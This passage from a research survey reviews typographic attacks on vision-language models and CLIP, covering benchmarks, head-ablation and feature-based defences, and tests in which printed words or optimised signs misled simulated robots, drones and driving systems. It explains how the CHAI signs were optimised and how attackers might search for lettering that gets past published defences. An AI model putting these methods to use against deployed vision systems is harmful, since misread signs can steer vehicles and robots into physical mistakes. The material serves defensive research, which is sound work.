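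*QuISE* tested two open models without answer options, having them answer in their own words about 1,810 pictures from the Berlin set and from Cao and colleagues' scene-fitted attacks. Replacing the attack word with one unrelated to the question or the picture raised accuracy by 8.4 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 6.0 for LLaVA-OneVision. Attack words can therefore mislead a model that has not been offered them as an answer, although the average effect was modest.

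### RIO-Bench: when to read and when to ignore

Waseda and colleagues, several of them at the Japanese self-driving company Turing, designed RIO-Bench (for Read-or-Ignore) to detect models that ignore all writing. Its questions cover both an object and some writing in the same photograph, each with and without an attack. A model that can't read would do well on the object questions under attack but fail the reading questions.

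The photographs come from TextVQA, a collection of photographs with questions about the writing in them. Waseda and colleagues wrote the object questions using the photographs' object labels, which come from another project. The test portion has 3,166 photographs.

Each object question has four options, and the wrong ones come from a hierarchy of categories, at different distances from the correct answer. For a traffic sign, "fire hydrant" is a close category, "house" is further away and "boy" is further still. A program prints one of the wrong options on the photograph, in a random colour and position that doesn't cover any existing text. For the reading questions, a language model writes a plausible wrong answer, such as "Go" where the sign reads "Stop", and the program adds it to the photograph. Waseda and colleagues kept it some distance from the real text because otherwise even people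 might not know which text the question referred to.

These are the results for six open models without any defence. The attacked scores are averages over the different difficulty levels:

| Model | Objects, no attack | Objects, attacked | Reading, no attack | Reading, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion | 93.5% | 73.7% | 49.5% | 45.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion | 92.5% | 68.3% | 54.5% | 49.7% |
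| SmolVLM, 2 billion | 92.1% | 51.3% | 72.3% | 66.3% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 11 billion | 95.5% | 59.2% | 65.5% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 96.9% | 65.9% | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 96.1% | 72.4% | 84.0% | 78.9% |

Qwen2.5-VL lost 31 points on object questions but fewer than 7 on reading questions. It could usually find the right text when asked about writing, but it had trouble ignoring a printed word when asked about something else.

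Written words lowered accuracy more when they were closer in meaning to the right answer. Qwen2.5-VL answered 71.5% of the object questions correctly when the written word was distant in meaning, such as "boy", and 58.0% when it was close, such as "fire hydrant". The unrelated words on the Berlin sticky notes are therefore a relatively mild form of the attack.

The two benchmarks can rank models in opposite orders, so no single figure for "robustness to typographic attacks" would describe both results. On the Berlin photographs, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 scored 54.7%, while *QuISE* reports 89.7% for Qwen2.5-VL. On RIO-Bench, LLaVA-1.5 scored 8 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL. LLaVA-1.5 answered only half of RIO-Bench's ordinary reading questions correctly, so it may have missed many of the attack words, which are small compared with a note in a close-up.

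RIO-Bench also includes an open question, which asks what objects are in the image. A program uses CLIP's text encoder to find the five category names closest to the model's answer, and scores each answer as follows:

$$\text{score} = [\text{a correct name is among the five}] - [\text{the attack word is among the five}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. An answer that includes only a correct name scores 1, one that includes both a correct name and the attack word scores 0, and one that includes only the attack word scores −1. The attack works even without a list of options. On a scale with a maximum of 100, Qwen2.5-VL fell from 59.6 without an attack to 26.0 with one, and Llama 3.2 Vision fell from 57.6 to 13.0.

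The scores for close attack words are probably too low, because the attack word "fire hydrant" may be among the five names closest to the answer "traffic sign" even if the printed word did not affect the answer. After Waseda and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL to resist the attack, it answered 99.2% of the multiple-choice questions with close words correctly. Its open-ended score for close words was only 44.2, compared with 59.3 for distant words. The measure also penalises answers that correctly report the writing.

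### Newer models

The closed models in the Berlin results date from 2024 (GPT-4o) and 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4). There appears to be no published test of how often false labels make the leading closed models of late 2026 misname objects, and the Berlin results can't show whether GPT-4o's remaining errors persist in these newer models.

Small open models have improved on the sticky notes. In *QuISE*'s August 2026 tests, the 8-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision scored 92.9% on the handwritten version, and InternVL3.5, at the same size, scored 78.7%. The LLaVA-1.6 model of similar size had scored 58.43%. GPT-4.1-mini already scores 99.1%, so the best models can no longer differ much on these photographs.

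On RIO-Bench, newer open models still make many mistakes. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, reported these scores on the attacked object questions, before applying their own defence:

| Model | Smaller version | Larger versions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 62.95% (4 billion) | 70.11% (8 billion), 64.98% (30 billion) |
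| InternVL3.5 | 58.24% (8 billion) | 53.07% (14 billion) |
| Gemma 3 | 44.35% (4 billion) | 48.24% (12 billion) |

The larger version did worse in two of these comparisons. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because scores changed by at most 0.8 points when Liu and colleagues repeated some of their later tests on the same benchmark. The largest Qwen3-VL activates only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, which may be why it did worse than the version with 8 billion. The benefit LLaVA seemed to get from a larger language model does not extend to all models.

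Two studies from September 2026 included more recent closed models, but neither tested them on naming objects under attack. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and several open models could tell real pictures from AI-generated ones. Added text made the models substantially less reliable, causing them to mistake some real pictures for fakes and some fakes for real pictures. This shows that recent models can still give too much weight to writing. But it is often hard to see whether a picture is AI-generated, so text may influence that judgement more than it would influence naming an apple.

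*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tested only reading, using 300 images in which two texts occupy the same space, one drawn in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. In one, the outlines spell "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading spells "HAPPY HUMAN". Ten people viewed the images at 512 × 512 pixels and read both texts completely in 96.0% of them.

Six models from the GPT-5.6, Gemini 3 and Claude families read the outlined text in 80.3% to 99.7% of cases but the shaded text in at most 1%. Telling them that there were two texts, and how to separate them, barely helped. Shrinking the images to 64 × 64 pixels made the outlines vanish, and the models then read the shaded text in 93.7% to 100% of cases, about as well as people did.

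The models could therefore read the shaded letters, but not when sharp outlines were in the same place. The word a model reads from the same sign can also change with the size of the image it receives. An attacker might use this to make a sign that a model reads differently from far away and close up, but İncidelen and colleagues did not test signs in real scenes and used only one style of lettering.

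## 2025–2026: finding and switching off the parts of CLIP that read

*Dyslexify*, a defence by Lorenz Hufe and colleagues, identifies the attention heads that bring written words into CLIP's embedding and switches them off. The defences described earlier did not require knowing how the words get there. Researchers can trace the route because, in a vision transformer, a word can reach the class token only through attention heads. Hufe, who had also worked on *SCAM*, first described the method with his team in 2025, in *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP*. They presented it under its present name at a conference in 2026.

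### Where the word reaches the class token

The team printed a wrong class name at a random place on each picture in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. At every layer of five OpenCLIP models, they trained two linear probes on the class token, one to predict the object and the other to predict the printed word.

The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did badly in the early layers, improved abruptly in the second half of the network and was more than 99% accurate at the last layer of all five models. Each layer has an attention block, made up of that layer's attention heads, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. The probes usually became more accurate after an attention block and less accurate after an MLP block, so the team looked among the attention heads for the source of the information about the written word.

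To find the right heads, they printed words at the bottom of 10,000 photographs that contained little other writing. They knew which patches the words covered, so they could calculate how much of each head's attention fell on the writing. This is the typographic attention score of head i in layer ℓ:

$$T_{i,\ell} = \sum_{x} \frac{\sum_t \mathbb{1}(t) \, A_{i,\ell,t}(x)}{\sum_t A_{i,\ell,t}(x)}$$

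Here $A_{i,\ell,t}(x)$ is the weight the head gives to patch t of image x when it updates the class token, and $\mathbb{1}(t)$ is 1 if the patch contains added text and 0 otherwise. The formula leaves out the head's weight on the class token itself. Suppose a head gives 40% of its weight to the class token, 45% to patches with text and 15% to the other patches. That image then adds 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75 to the head's score.

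In the smallest model, ViT-B, most heads did not attend especially strongly to the writing. A few scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all of them in the second half of the network. The word probe began to improve rapidly only after the layers with these heads.

### Removing heads one at a time

A high score shows that a head attends to the part of the picture with the writing. It doesn't show that the head passes the word on, or that CLIP can do without it. *Dyslexify* therefore tests each head before removing it:

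1. Rank all heads by their typographic attention score.
2. Take the next head on the list, set its contribution to the class token to zero, and measure accuracy on pictures with and without added words.
3. If accuracy on the attacked pictures doesn't improve, put the head back and go on to the next one.
4. If it does improve, leave the head off, unless accuracy on ordinary pictures would then be 1 percentage point or more below the original model's. In that case, stop.
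5. Stop as well after ten unhelpful heads in a row.

The method needs no training, and it leaves the patch tokens as they were. It removed 8 heads from ViT-B and between 24 and 29 from each of the four larger models. By the paper's count, this was at most 10.1% of a model's heads. (That figure is for ViT-L, which the paper lists with 288 heads, or 12 per layer. The standard design has 16 per layer, which would make the share 7.6%.)

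The team then tested whether these heads cause the mistakes by changing where they attend. The test sets the weight on the class token to a chosen value α and scales the weights on the patches, A, to fill the rest:

$$A^{\alpha} = \left[\alpha, \; (1-\alpha)\,\frac{A}{\|A\|}\right]$$

With α = 0.7, the head in the invented example would give 22.5% of its weight to the text and 7.5% to the other patches. With α = 1, it would pass on nothing from the picture. As α rose, CLIP became less likely to answer with the printed word and more likely to name the object. One figure caption in the paper reverses this relationship, which doesn't fit the formula. For one firearm labelled "banana", CLIP's score for "firearm" rose from 3.2% before the defence to 75.4% after it.

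The heads seem to do something like this on their own. The highest-scoring head in ViT-B gave more weight to the patches when a picture had a word printed on it. Ordinary ImageNet pictures split into two groups by this weight, and those in the higher-weight group had watermarks or copyright tags. When there is nothing to read, the head apparently leaves most of its weight on the class token, which would explain why removing the head does so little harm on ordinary pictures.

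### Gains and losses

ViT-G gained the most on ImageNet-100 with added words, where its accuracy rose from 46.70% to 68.76%. All five models also improved by 9 to 31 points on each of the three older sets of photographs with handwritten notes. Accuracy on ordinary pictures mostly stayed within a point of the original. The largest loss was 1.74 points, for ViT-L on pictures of aircraft.

The team compared the method with Defense-Prefix, the invented word that Azuma and Matsui add to each label, on ViT-L:

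| Test | No defence | Defense-Prefix | *Dyslexify* |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 54.40% | 62.20% | 71.00% |
| Materzyńska's photographs (the Disentangling set) | 50.56% | 82.78% | 60.56% |
| Ilharco's photographs | 61.81% | 71.82% | 76.36% |
| Ordinary ImageNet-100 | 79.76% | 81.70% | 79.52% |
| Ordinary food pictures | 90.48% | 89.83% | 89.31% |
| Ordinary aircraft pictures | 36.36% | 32.94% | 34.62% |

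Neither defence is better on every dataset. The 22-point difference on Materzyńska's photographs comes from only 40 pictures, so a few objects or words could account for much of it. On the much larger RTA-100, *Dyslexify* did about 9 points better.

### Words on skin lesions

The same paper also tests WhyLesionCLIP, a version of ViT-L adapted to photographs of skin lesions. The team printed wrong diagnoses on the pictures, then used ISIC2019, one of the four collections, to search for the heads to remove.

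| Collection | No added text | Added text | Added text, heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 (benign or malignant) | 77.80% | 55.19% | 70.92% |
| Melanoma | 84.10% | 62.10% | 81.40% |
| BCN20k | 31.99% | 19.65% | 26.46% |
| HAM10k | 35.66% | 19.48% | 24.42% |

The largest loss from added text stated in the paper is 22.1 points, although its figures for ISIC2019 give 22.6. The largest recovery was 19.3 points, on the melanoma pictures. On HAM10k, where the model chooses among seven diagnoses, removing the heads recovered less than a third of the loss.

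The test shows that adapting CLIP to a specialised task doesn't remove the weakness. It's unclear whether anyone would print "benign" on a picture of a melanoma, and the paper doesn't describe a case. Incidental writing may be more common in medicine than deliberate attacks. The team's probes identified added words more accurately in a related model for chest X-rays, perhaps because X-rays often have letters such as "R" on them.

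### Smaller parts than heads

A head can have several functions, so two other teams looked for smaller units. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of features, only a small share of which are active at a time. These features are often easier to interpret than single neurons. For CLIP's ViT-B/32, the autoencoder replaced the 768 numbers for each token with 49,152 possible features.

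The team looked for features in the last layer that were more active on pictures with a printed word than on the same pictures without one, then included features that pointed in similar directions. They set the resulting 495 features, about 1% of the total, to zero.

| Defence | RTA-100 | Ilharco's photographs | Materzyńska's photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
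| Features removed | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Removing the features lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by 0.7 points. Joseph and colleagues present their method as better than Defense-Prefix on Ilharco's photographs, but one point on that set is about one picture. Defense-Prefix works on the labels and the autoencoder works on the picture, so a user can apply both. On one of the three sets, the gains partly added up.

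In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) traced connections between CLIP's components. They ran the model on a picture with an attack word and on the same picture without it. Then, one connection at a time, they replaced the signal from the first run with the signal from the second. If this hardly changed the score for the attack word, they dropped the connection. The remaining connections formed a "circuit" for the attack. To defend the model, they calculated the average difference that the attack made to the signal at each point of the circuit and removed that part of the signal.

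The team did this for 13 attack words that worked well. With large letters, the average attack success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, and with small letters from 39.4% to 1.6%. Accuracy on the attacked pictures rose less, from 34.7% to about 50%, which was still below the 57% on ordinary pictures. The model mostly stopped answering with the attack word, but it still didn't recognise the object in some pictures. When the text was in a border around the picture, the defence also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures, from 57.1% to 49.9%. The team had already studied these attack words, so the results may not extend to new ones.

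The defence worked even when the team changed only connections in the early layers. In *Dyslexify*, the word appeared late, but those probes examined only the class token. The patch tokens presumably contain the writing from the beginning, and the heads found by Hufe's team transfer it to the class token later.

Żukowska and colleagues also found that when they repeated the search for a circuit for the same object class, the resulting circuits overlapped by only 60% to 80%. They suggest that the model has several partly redundant ways to compute the same answer. If that is also true of reading, switching off one set of heads may leave the model with other ways to read.

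### Finding the heads in seconds

*Dyslexify* reruns the model on labelled pictures for every head it considers, which took about an hour for ViT-B and six and a half hours for ViT-L. Liu and colleagues, whose paper also gives the RIO-Bench scores for Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, replaced this with a calculation that takes 7.5 to 45.7 seconds and needs no labels. They also objected to ranking heads by attention alone, since a head can attend to a patch without passing on much information from it.

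Their method takes random directions in the space of a head's output, 16 for each dimension of that space, on the assumption that some will roughly match a concept such as "there is writing here". For a direction u, let $V_j$ be the amount of it in the information from patch j. The head passes on the weighted sum $F = \sum_j A_j V_j$. The calculation then asks how F would change if the head attended slightly more to patch j. With $s_j$ as the raw attention value before the softmax, the answer is

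$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = A_j \, (V_j - F)$$

A patch gets a high value if the head attends to it and it contains more of the direction than the head's weighted average, F. Suppose a head gives half its attention to a patch with text and half to a patch with a cat, and the amounts of the direction in them are 2 and 0. Then F is 1, the text patch gets 0.5 and the cat patch gets −0.5. Swapping the amounts would swap the values but leave the typographic attention score unchanged.

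The method keeps the positive values and compares their average inside and outside the text:

$$\text{text attribution score} = \frac{M_{\text{text}}}{M_{\text{text}} + M_{\text{rest}}}$$

It averages this score over all directions and over 1,280 pictures with text added in the margins. In each of the last 20% of layers, it selects the heads that score at least one standard deviation above the layer's average and moves all their attention to the class token, as with α = 1 above. On ViT-H, it selected 15 heads this way, and accuracy on RTA-100 rose from 53.4% to about 76%. With a stricter threshold, it selected 4 heads, and accuracy reached 66.5%.

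In November 2026, Liu and colleagues published a second method, which trains a separate feature dictionary, similar to a sparse autoencoder, for each head. One way to use it requires no added text. For each feature, the method collects the pictures that activate it most and measures how similar their CLIP embeddings are. The pictures for a Siamese cat feature are similar, while those for a writing feature include product labels, book covers and watermarked photographs, which have little in common besides text. The method then switches off the heads whose features have unusually dissimilar pictures.

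The November method also has a version that leaves the selected heads on most of the time. It measures how strongly each head normally contributes to the class token on pictures without text, and switches the head off only when its contribution is unusually strong. The table shows average accuracies over five CLIP models trained on LAION-2B:

| Defence | RTA-100 | Materzyńska's photographs | Ilharco's photographs | Ordinary ImageNet-100 |
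|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 51.3% | 54.8% | 81.5% |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 81.4% |
| *Dyslexify*, as published | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.2% | 81.0% |
| Random directions | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% | 81.0% |
| Feature dictionary, heads always off | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 80.5% |
| Feature dictionary, heads off when unusually active | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% | 81.4% |

The last two rows come from the November paper, which started from a lower accuracy on Materzyńska's photographs (45.6%), so small differences between them and the other rows mean little. Even so, the more elaborate method does not clearly improve on random directions. Its main advantage appears in the last row, where it gives up some protection but loses almost no accuracy on ordinary pictures.

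With random directions, the five models still chose the attack word on about 17% of the RTA-100 photographs, down from 38%. The choice of heads also depends on the data. When Liu and colleagues reran *Dyslexify* with far fewer pictures, ViT-H's score on Materzyńska's photographs fell from the original paper's 72.2% to 53.9%, while ViT-G's rose by 8 points. Hufe's team, however, had reported that a much smaller sample gives nearly the same heads.

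Liu and colleagues checked what the heads respond to by replacing the added words with scrambled letter shapes. The ranking of the heads hardly changed in ViT-B/16 (correlation 0.98) and changed only somewhat in ViT-H (0.79), so the heads seem to respond to the look of writing, whether or not it spells a word. In ViT-B/16, a plain or blank border identified the important heads about as well as real words did, so some of its "reading" heads may attend to the edges of the picture instead. Hufe's team put all its test words at the bottom edge, so its ranking could have the same problem, though the accuracy test for each head should remove most of the heads wrongly identified as important.

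### Chat models still receive the letters

All of these gains are for CLIP as a classifier. Hufe's team acknowledges that the writing can still reach LLaVA and similar models through the patch tokens, which *Dyslexify* leaves unchanged.

Liu and colleagues tried to extend their repair to such models. They searched the vision encoders of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 for reading heads and set the output of these heads to zero for every patch. Many of these encoders have no class token, so the team used the first patch, in the top left corner, as a stand-in. The accuracies are for RIO-Bench's object questions with a misleading word in the picture:

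| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion parameters | 62.95% | 63.92% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 70.11% | 71.69% |
| Qwen3-VL, 30 billion | 64.98% | 66.11% |
| InternVL3.5, 8 billion | 58.24% | 58.47% |
| InternVL3.5, 14 billion | 53.07% | 53.08% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 44.35% | 46.07% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 48.24% | 49.78% |

The paper's abstract calls these gains substantial, but none is larger than 2 points, whereas the same method improved CLIP classifiers by 12 to 23 points on RTA-100. The top left patch may be a poor stand-in for a class token. A more basic problem is that a patch covering part of a word contains those pixels from the start, while the class token needs heads to bring it the writing. Switching off heads in the last layers can't remove the pixels from the patches, and the language model can put the letters together. So far, the repair hasn't carried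 over to chat models to any useful degree.

### Editing the picture instead

*QuISE*, the defence that checks for agreement between two edited copies of a picture, avoids the problem by replacing the misleading words before the model answers. It doesn't need access to the model's internals, so it also works on closed models.

The choice of irrelevant words comes from the test in which two open models answered questions about 1,810 pictures in their own words. The researchers replaced the attack word with text that was relevant to the question, to the picture, to both or to neither. Whether the new text fitted the picture made a difference of 10 to 12 points when the text was relevant to the question, but hardly mattered when it was not. Text seems to mislead a model mainly when it looks like a possible answer.

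To apply this, *QuISE* has the model list the text it can read and choose the parts that could affect its answer. A text-recognition program locates those parts, and a second program paints over them. The model then checks words from a fixed list of abstract terms against the question and the cleaned picture. A third program takes two of the words that pass and draws each into its own copy of the picture. A single question can therefore take half a dozen calls to the model instead of one.

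The researchers tested four models on 8,558 attacked pictures, more than half of which used the hard self-generated attacks. The recovery rate is the share of errors caused by the attack that the defence corrected, and the harm rate is the share of correct answers on attacked pictures that it made wrong.

| Model | Accuracy under attack | With *QuISE* | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
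| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 46.8% | 78.0% | 73.9% | 0.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 8 billion | 43.8% | 73.3% | 75.0% | 0.5% |
| InternVL3.5, 8 billion | 33.2% | 63.4% | 70.3% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 85.8% | 67.9% | 0.8% |

These gains are far larger than those from switching off heads in chat models, though on different tests. On the same pictures, *Dyslexify* raised a CLIP classifier's score from 37.2% to 64.8%, with a recovery rate of 57.9%. The defences are harder to compare on a single model because they suit different kinds of system.

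### The price of not reading

Hufe's team calls its repaired models "dyslexic" and measured how much reading ability they lost. The models had to pick the word shown in a picture from a list of candidates. With the shorter of two lists, accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% for ViT-B and from 74.8% to 54.5% for the largest model, ViT-bigG. The team advises against using these models where text matters and recommends them for safety-critical systems where manipulation is the greater danger.

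Those two conditions often occur together. A system that identifies vehicles may need to read the word "ambulance", and a model that can't read the "R" on an X-ray loses a clue to which side of the body the image shows. The loss of reading is also only partial. If a model still picks the right word more than half the time, an attack word can still reach the class token.

A simpler defence did better on one test. At a reviewer's suggestion, the *Dyslexify* team ran a text detector on each picture and blurred whatever it found. On ImageNet-100 with added words, this beat switching off heads by 2 to 11 points for all five models, and accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed within 0.3 points of the original. The test favours the detector because the words were printed in three common fonts, and the team didn't report results for handwritten notes. Blurring also adds work for every picture, whereas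 switching off heads adds none once it is done. But blurring leaves the model intact, so a system could classify the object from the blurred copy and read the signs in the original, much as Apple's researchers had suggested when they filtered CLIP's training data.

In *QuISE*, the second edited copy protects the model's ability to read. Qwen2.5-VL kept 40% of its score on ordinary reading questions with one edited copy, about 80% with two, and 83% when three copies had to agree. Deleting the text was 1 to 2.5 points better against attacks, but kept 37 to 42 points less of the models' reading scores. The loss of a fifth with two copies is still considerable for a system that has to read road signs.

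### Attackers who know the defence

Researchers usually expect a defence to be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed by someone who knows how the defence works. *Dyslexify* reports no such test and argues that one isn't feasible, because typographic attacks are "inherently non-differentiable", meaning that words change in discrete steps and an attacker cannot follow gradients towards a better one.

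This explains why searching with gradients is difficult, but an attacker can instead try many words, run the defended model on each picture and keep the words that fool it. OpenAI's team found some of the first attack words by brute force. Hufe's team has released its repaired models, so an attacker can run this search on their own computer.

Such a search would also take little compute. Trying 500 words in 10 sizes and 9 positions would require 45,000 pictures. To choose 8 heads for ViT-B, *Dyslexify* had to run the model on about 100,000 pictures, with and without added words, at least 8 times, which took 64 minutes on one processor. At that speed, 45,000 pictures would take about two minutes. An attacker could also use gradients to search over colour, opacity and position, because these vary continuously.

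The paper warns that attackers could design inputs that draw more attention from the reading heads. This would strengthen an attack on ordinary CLIP. It wouldn't help against a model with those heads switched off, so the attacker would instead look for lettering that fools the model through the remaining ones. Some notes work without any such search, since 17% of the RTA-100 photographs still fooled Liu and colleagues' repaired models.

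The version that switches heads off only when they are unusually active might also miss small or faint writing that keeps them just below the threshold. *QuISE* keeps the original answer whenever it fails to locate the text, so an attacker could look for lettering that the chat model can read but the text-recognition program cannot. Its tests include self-generated attacks, but these were not designed to get past *QuISE*. None of these papers reports a search for attacks that beat its own defence, so their accuracies under attack are best read as upper limits on accuracy against a determined attacker.

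## 2024–2026: wrong actions by cars, drones and robots

In a car, drone or robot, a program uses a vision model's answer to steer, land or grasp, so a misread word can lead to a physical mistake. Between 2024 and 2026, several teams tested how often this happens, mostly in simulation or with still pictures. Some of the signs they used carried false labels, and others carried instructions, which exploit a different weakness.

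### Questions about traffic

*Towards Transferable Attacks Against Vision-LLMs in Autonomous Driving with Typography* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of driving, though no vehicle drove in its tests. Four open models (LLaVA, Qwen-VL, VILA and Imp) were asked questions about traffic pictures, such as how many cars there were or what the car should do next. A language model received each question with its correct answer and wrote a short wrong one, which a program then drew into the picture.

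The scores measure how often a model gave exactly the same answer with the added text as without it. On 1,000 questions about real street scenes, they ranged from 32% for Qwen-VL to 52% for Imp. On counting questions about simulated scenes, they ranged from 17% to 35%. These figures can't be converted into attack success rates, because a changed answer is not necessarily the one the attacker wrote, and a long answer can change in wording without changing in meaning. However, a second measure, designed to compare meaning, gave similar results on the street scenes (33% to 54%).

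Some versions of the text also had a prefix worded like a command. When the text contained false answers to several questions, adding the prefix made all four models change more answers when the questions mixed counting and recognition, but fewer when all the questions were about counting. The false answers evidently caused most of the changes.

The team also computed faint pixel changes on CLIP and tried them on another model, apparently Qwen-VL. That model still gave its original answer 37% of the time with the pixel changes and 7% of the time with text in the picture, so text was the stronger attack when the attacker lacked full access to the model. Fort had found pixel changes stronger than stickers when the attacker had full access.

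### A false label in a robot's map

In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) traced the effect of a false label through to a simulated robot's physical actions. The robot had to find an object in a furnished home, pick it up and put it down elsewhere. The homes came from the Habitat simulator, and the trained robot came from the HomeRobot benchmark.

HomeRobot recognises objects with a detector called DETIC, which, according to Iranmanesh and Liu, typographic attacks don't affect. To represent other robots that rely on CLIP, they added a frozen CLIP encoder and let it overrule DETIC's labels. They had first confirmed that stickers could fool one of these robots, a navigation system called EmbCLIP, but gave no success rate. The results therefore show what can happen in a robot of this design and are not evidence of a flaw in HomeRobot itself.

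Classifiers usually compare one picture with many labels. This robot compares many objects with one label, the name of the thing the user asked for. DETIC draws a box around each object, and CLIP computes the similarity $s_i$ between that part of the picture and the name. The program labels the best match as the requested object if

$$\max_i s_i > 0.28$$

Without an attack, the correct object scored between 0.28 and 0.30 and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25. Iranmanesh and Liu argue that a sticker with the object's name scores about as high as the object, so no threshold could separate the two.

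Suppose a user asks the robot to take a cup to a table. A successful attack then goes like this:

1. Someone leaves a sticker with the word "cup" in the home, and the robot comes across it before the real cup.
2. DETIC draws a box around the sticker. CLIP's score for it is above 0.28, so the program labels it as the cup.
3. The program uses the depth camera to calculate the sticker's position and saves the label in a three-dimensional map made up of 5-centimetre cells.
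4. The planning program looks up "cup" in the map and sends the robot to the saved position.
5. When the robot arrives, the planner tells it to pick up the object there, without running CLIP again.
6. The robot carries the sticker to the table and puts it down. The real cup stays where it was.

The robot's mistake lasts for the rest of the task because the program never checks a label once it is in the map, whereas an ordinary classifier's mistake affects only one picture. In several runs, the robot classified the sticker early on, explored elsewhere for several seconds and then returned to pick it up, so the false label doesn't depend on the sticker staying in view.

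Without any stickers, the robot completed only 10 of the benchmark's 1,199 tasks, and in another 49 it failed only at the last step, putting the object down. Iranmanesh and Liu used only these 59 episodes, because in the others they could not have distinguished the sticker's effect from the robot's usual failures. They counted an attack as successful if the robot picked up anything other than the requested object, which it did in 40 of the 59 episodes (67.8%). In seven of the 40, the robot delivered the wrong object. In the other 33, it carried the wrong object to the right place but failed to put it down, as it had before the attack. The remaining 19 attacks apparently failed because CLIP never had a clear enough view of the word.

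In 37 of the 40 successful attacks, the robot picked up the sticker itself. The simulator attaches an object to the gripper if the robot is close enough, without modelling contact, so a real robot might fail to lift a sticker off a table. The other three cases are more worrying because the robot picked up a knife. The sticker was partly hidden behind the knife, and CLIP scored the knife and the word together. The word probably caused the errors, since ordinary objects never scored above 0.25, but the paper reports no test with blank stickers.

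Iranmanesh and Liu propose three safeguards but did not test any of them. The robot could require a label to hold from several viewpoints before saving it, treat parts of a picture that contain writing as unreliable, or run the classifier again just before grasping. Running the classifier again might not have helped much here, because the sticker was still visible when the robot reached for the object, and CLIP could easily have made the same mistake.

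### Signs designed for drones and cars

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, designed signs automatically and tested them on four systems:

- a drone that has to make an emergency landing and chooses between an empty roof and a crowded one
- DriveLM, a driving system that answers a series of questions about pictures from six cameras and then chooses an action
- CloudTrack, which searches for a described object from a drone and tracks it
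- a small robotic car that should stop because another vehicle is in its way

Each system ran with either GPT-4o or InternVL2.5, an open model with 8 billion parameters. For the first three, the team added signs digitally to still pictures. The drone pictures came from a simulator, and the driving pictures were photographs of real streets. The team printed the signs for the robotic car.

To design a sign, a language model proposes short texts, and the program tries them on the target model and reports back which ones worked. An optimiser then varies the sign's appearance. The method looks for one sign that works on as many pictures as possible:

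$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i \mathbb{1}\left[\, f(p, g(I_i, \pi)) = y_i \,\right]$$

Here π stands for the sign's text and appearance, g adds the sign to picture $I_i$, f is the model's answer to the system's prompt p, and $y_i$ is the answer the attacker wants. The attacker doesn't need to see inside the model but must know the prompt and test signs on the model beforehand, which takes more preparation than sticking a note on an apple.

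The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer. "Design pictures" are those used to develop the sign. The rates without a sign are for the new pictures.

| System and model | No sign | Sign, design pictures | Sign, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, GPT-4o | 0% | 72.75% | 71.38% |
| Landing, InternVL2.5 | 21.88% | 66.43% | 52.22% |
| DriveLM, GPT-4o | 2.08% | 81.78% | 81.92% |
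| DriveLM, InternVL2.5 | 33.08% | 54.74% | 51.25% |
| CloudTrack, GPT-4o | 0% | 92.00% | 91.00% |
| CloudTrack, InternVL2.5 | 15.00% | 92.50% | 66.50% |

Some press accounts give slightly different numbers. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* gives 68.1% for landing and 95.5% for tracking. The paper's introduction also gives 95.5% for tracking, but its detailed results give 92%.

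GPT-4o was safer than InternVL2.5 when there was no sign, but it was easier to fool with a sign on new pictures. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's better reading. InternVL2.5 already gave the attacker's answer for a third of the driving pictures without a sign, so adding the sign raised that share by only about 18 percentage points.

As a baseline, Burbano and colleagues adapted *SceneTAP*, Cao and colleagues' method for fitting text into a scene. It fooled GPT-4o in 6.25% of the landing pictures and 77% of the tracking pictures. *SceneTAP* designs a new text for each picture, so the attacker has to know exactly what the camera will see. When Burbano's team also designed a separate landing sign for each picture, their success rate rose to 84.35% on the pictures the signs were made for but fell to 48.44% on new ones.

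They also used full access to an open LLaVA model to compute an adversarial patch for the landing task. The patch succeeded 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the picture, and only 40% when it covered 64%. For systems that reason in words, readable text may be a more practical attack than a computed patch.

### What the vehicles actually did

The landing test was the only one in which the model's answers controlled a simulated drone in flight. One roof was clear, and the other was covered in debris. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but it landed among the debris in 92% of runs when the other roof had a sign. The sign was a false label rather than an order because it made a claim about the roof.

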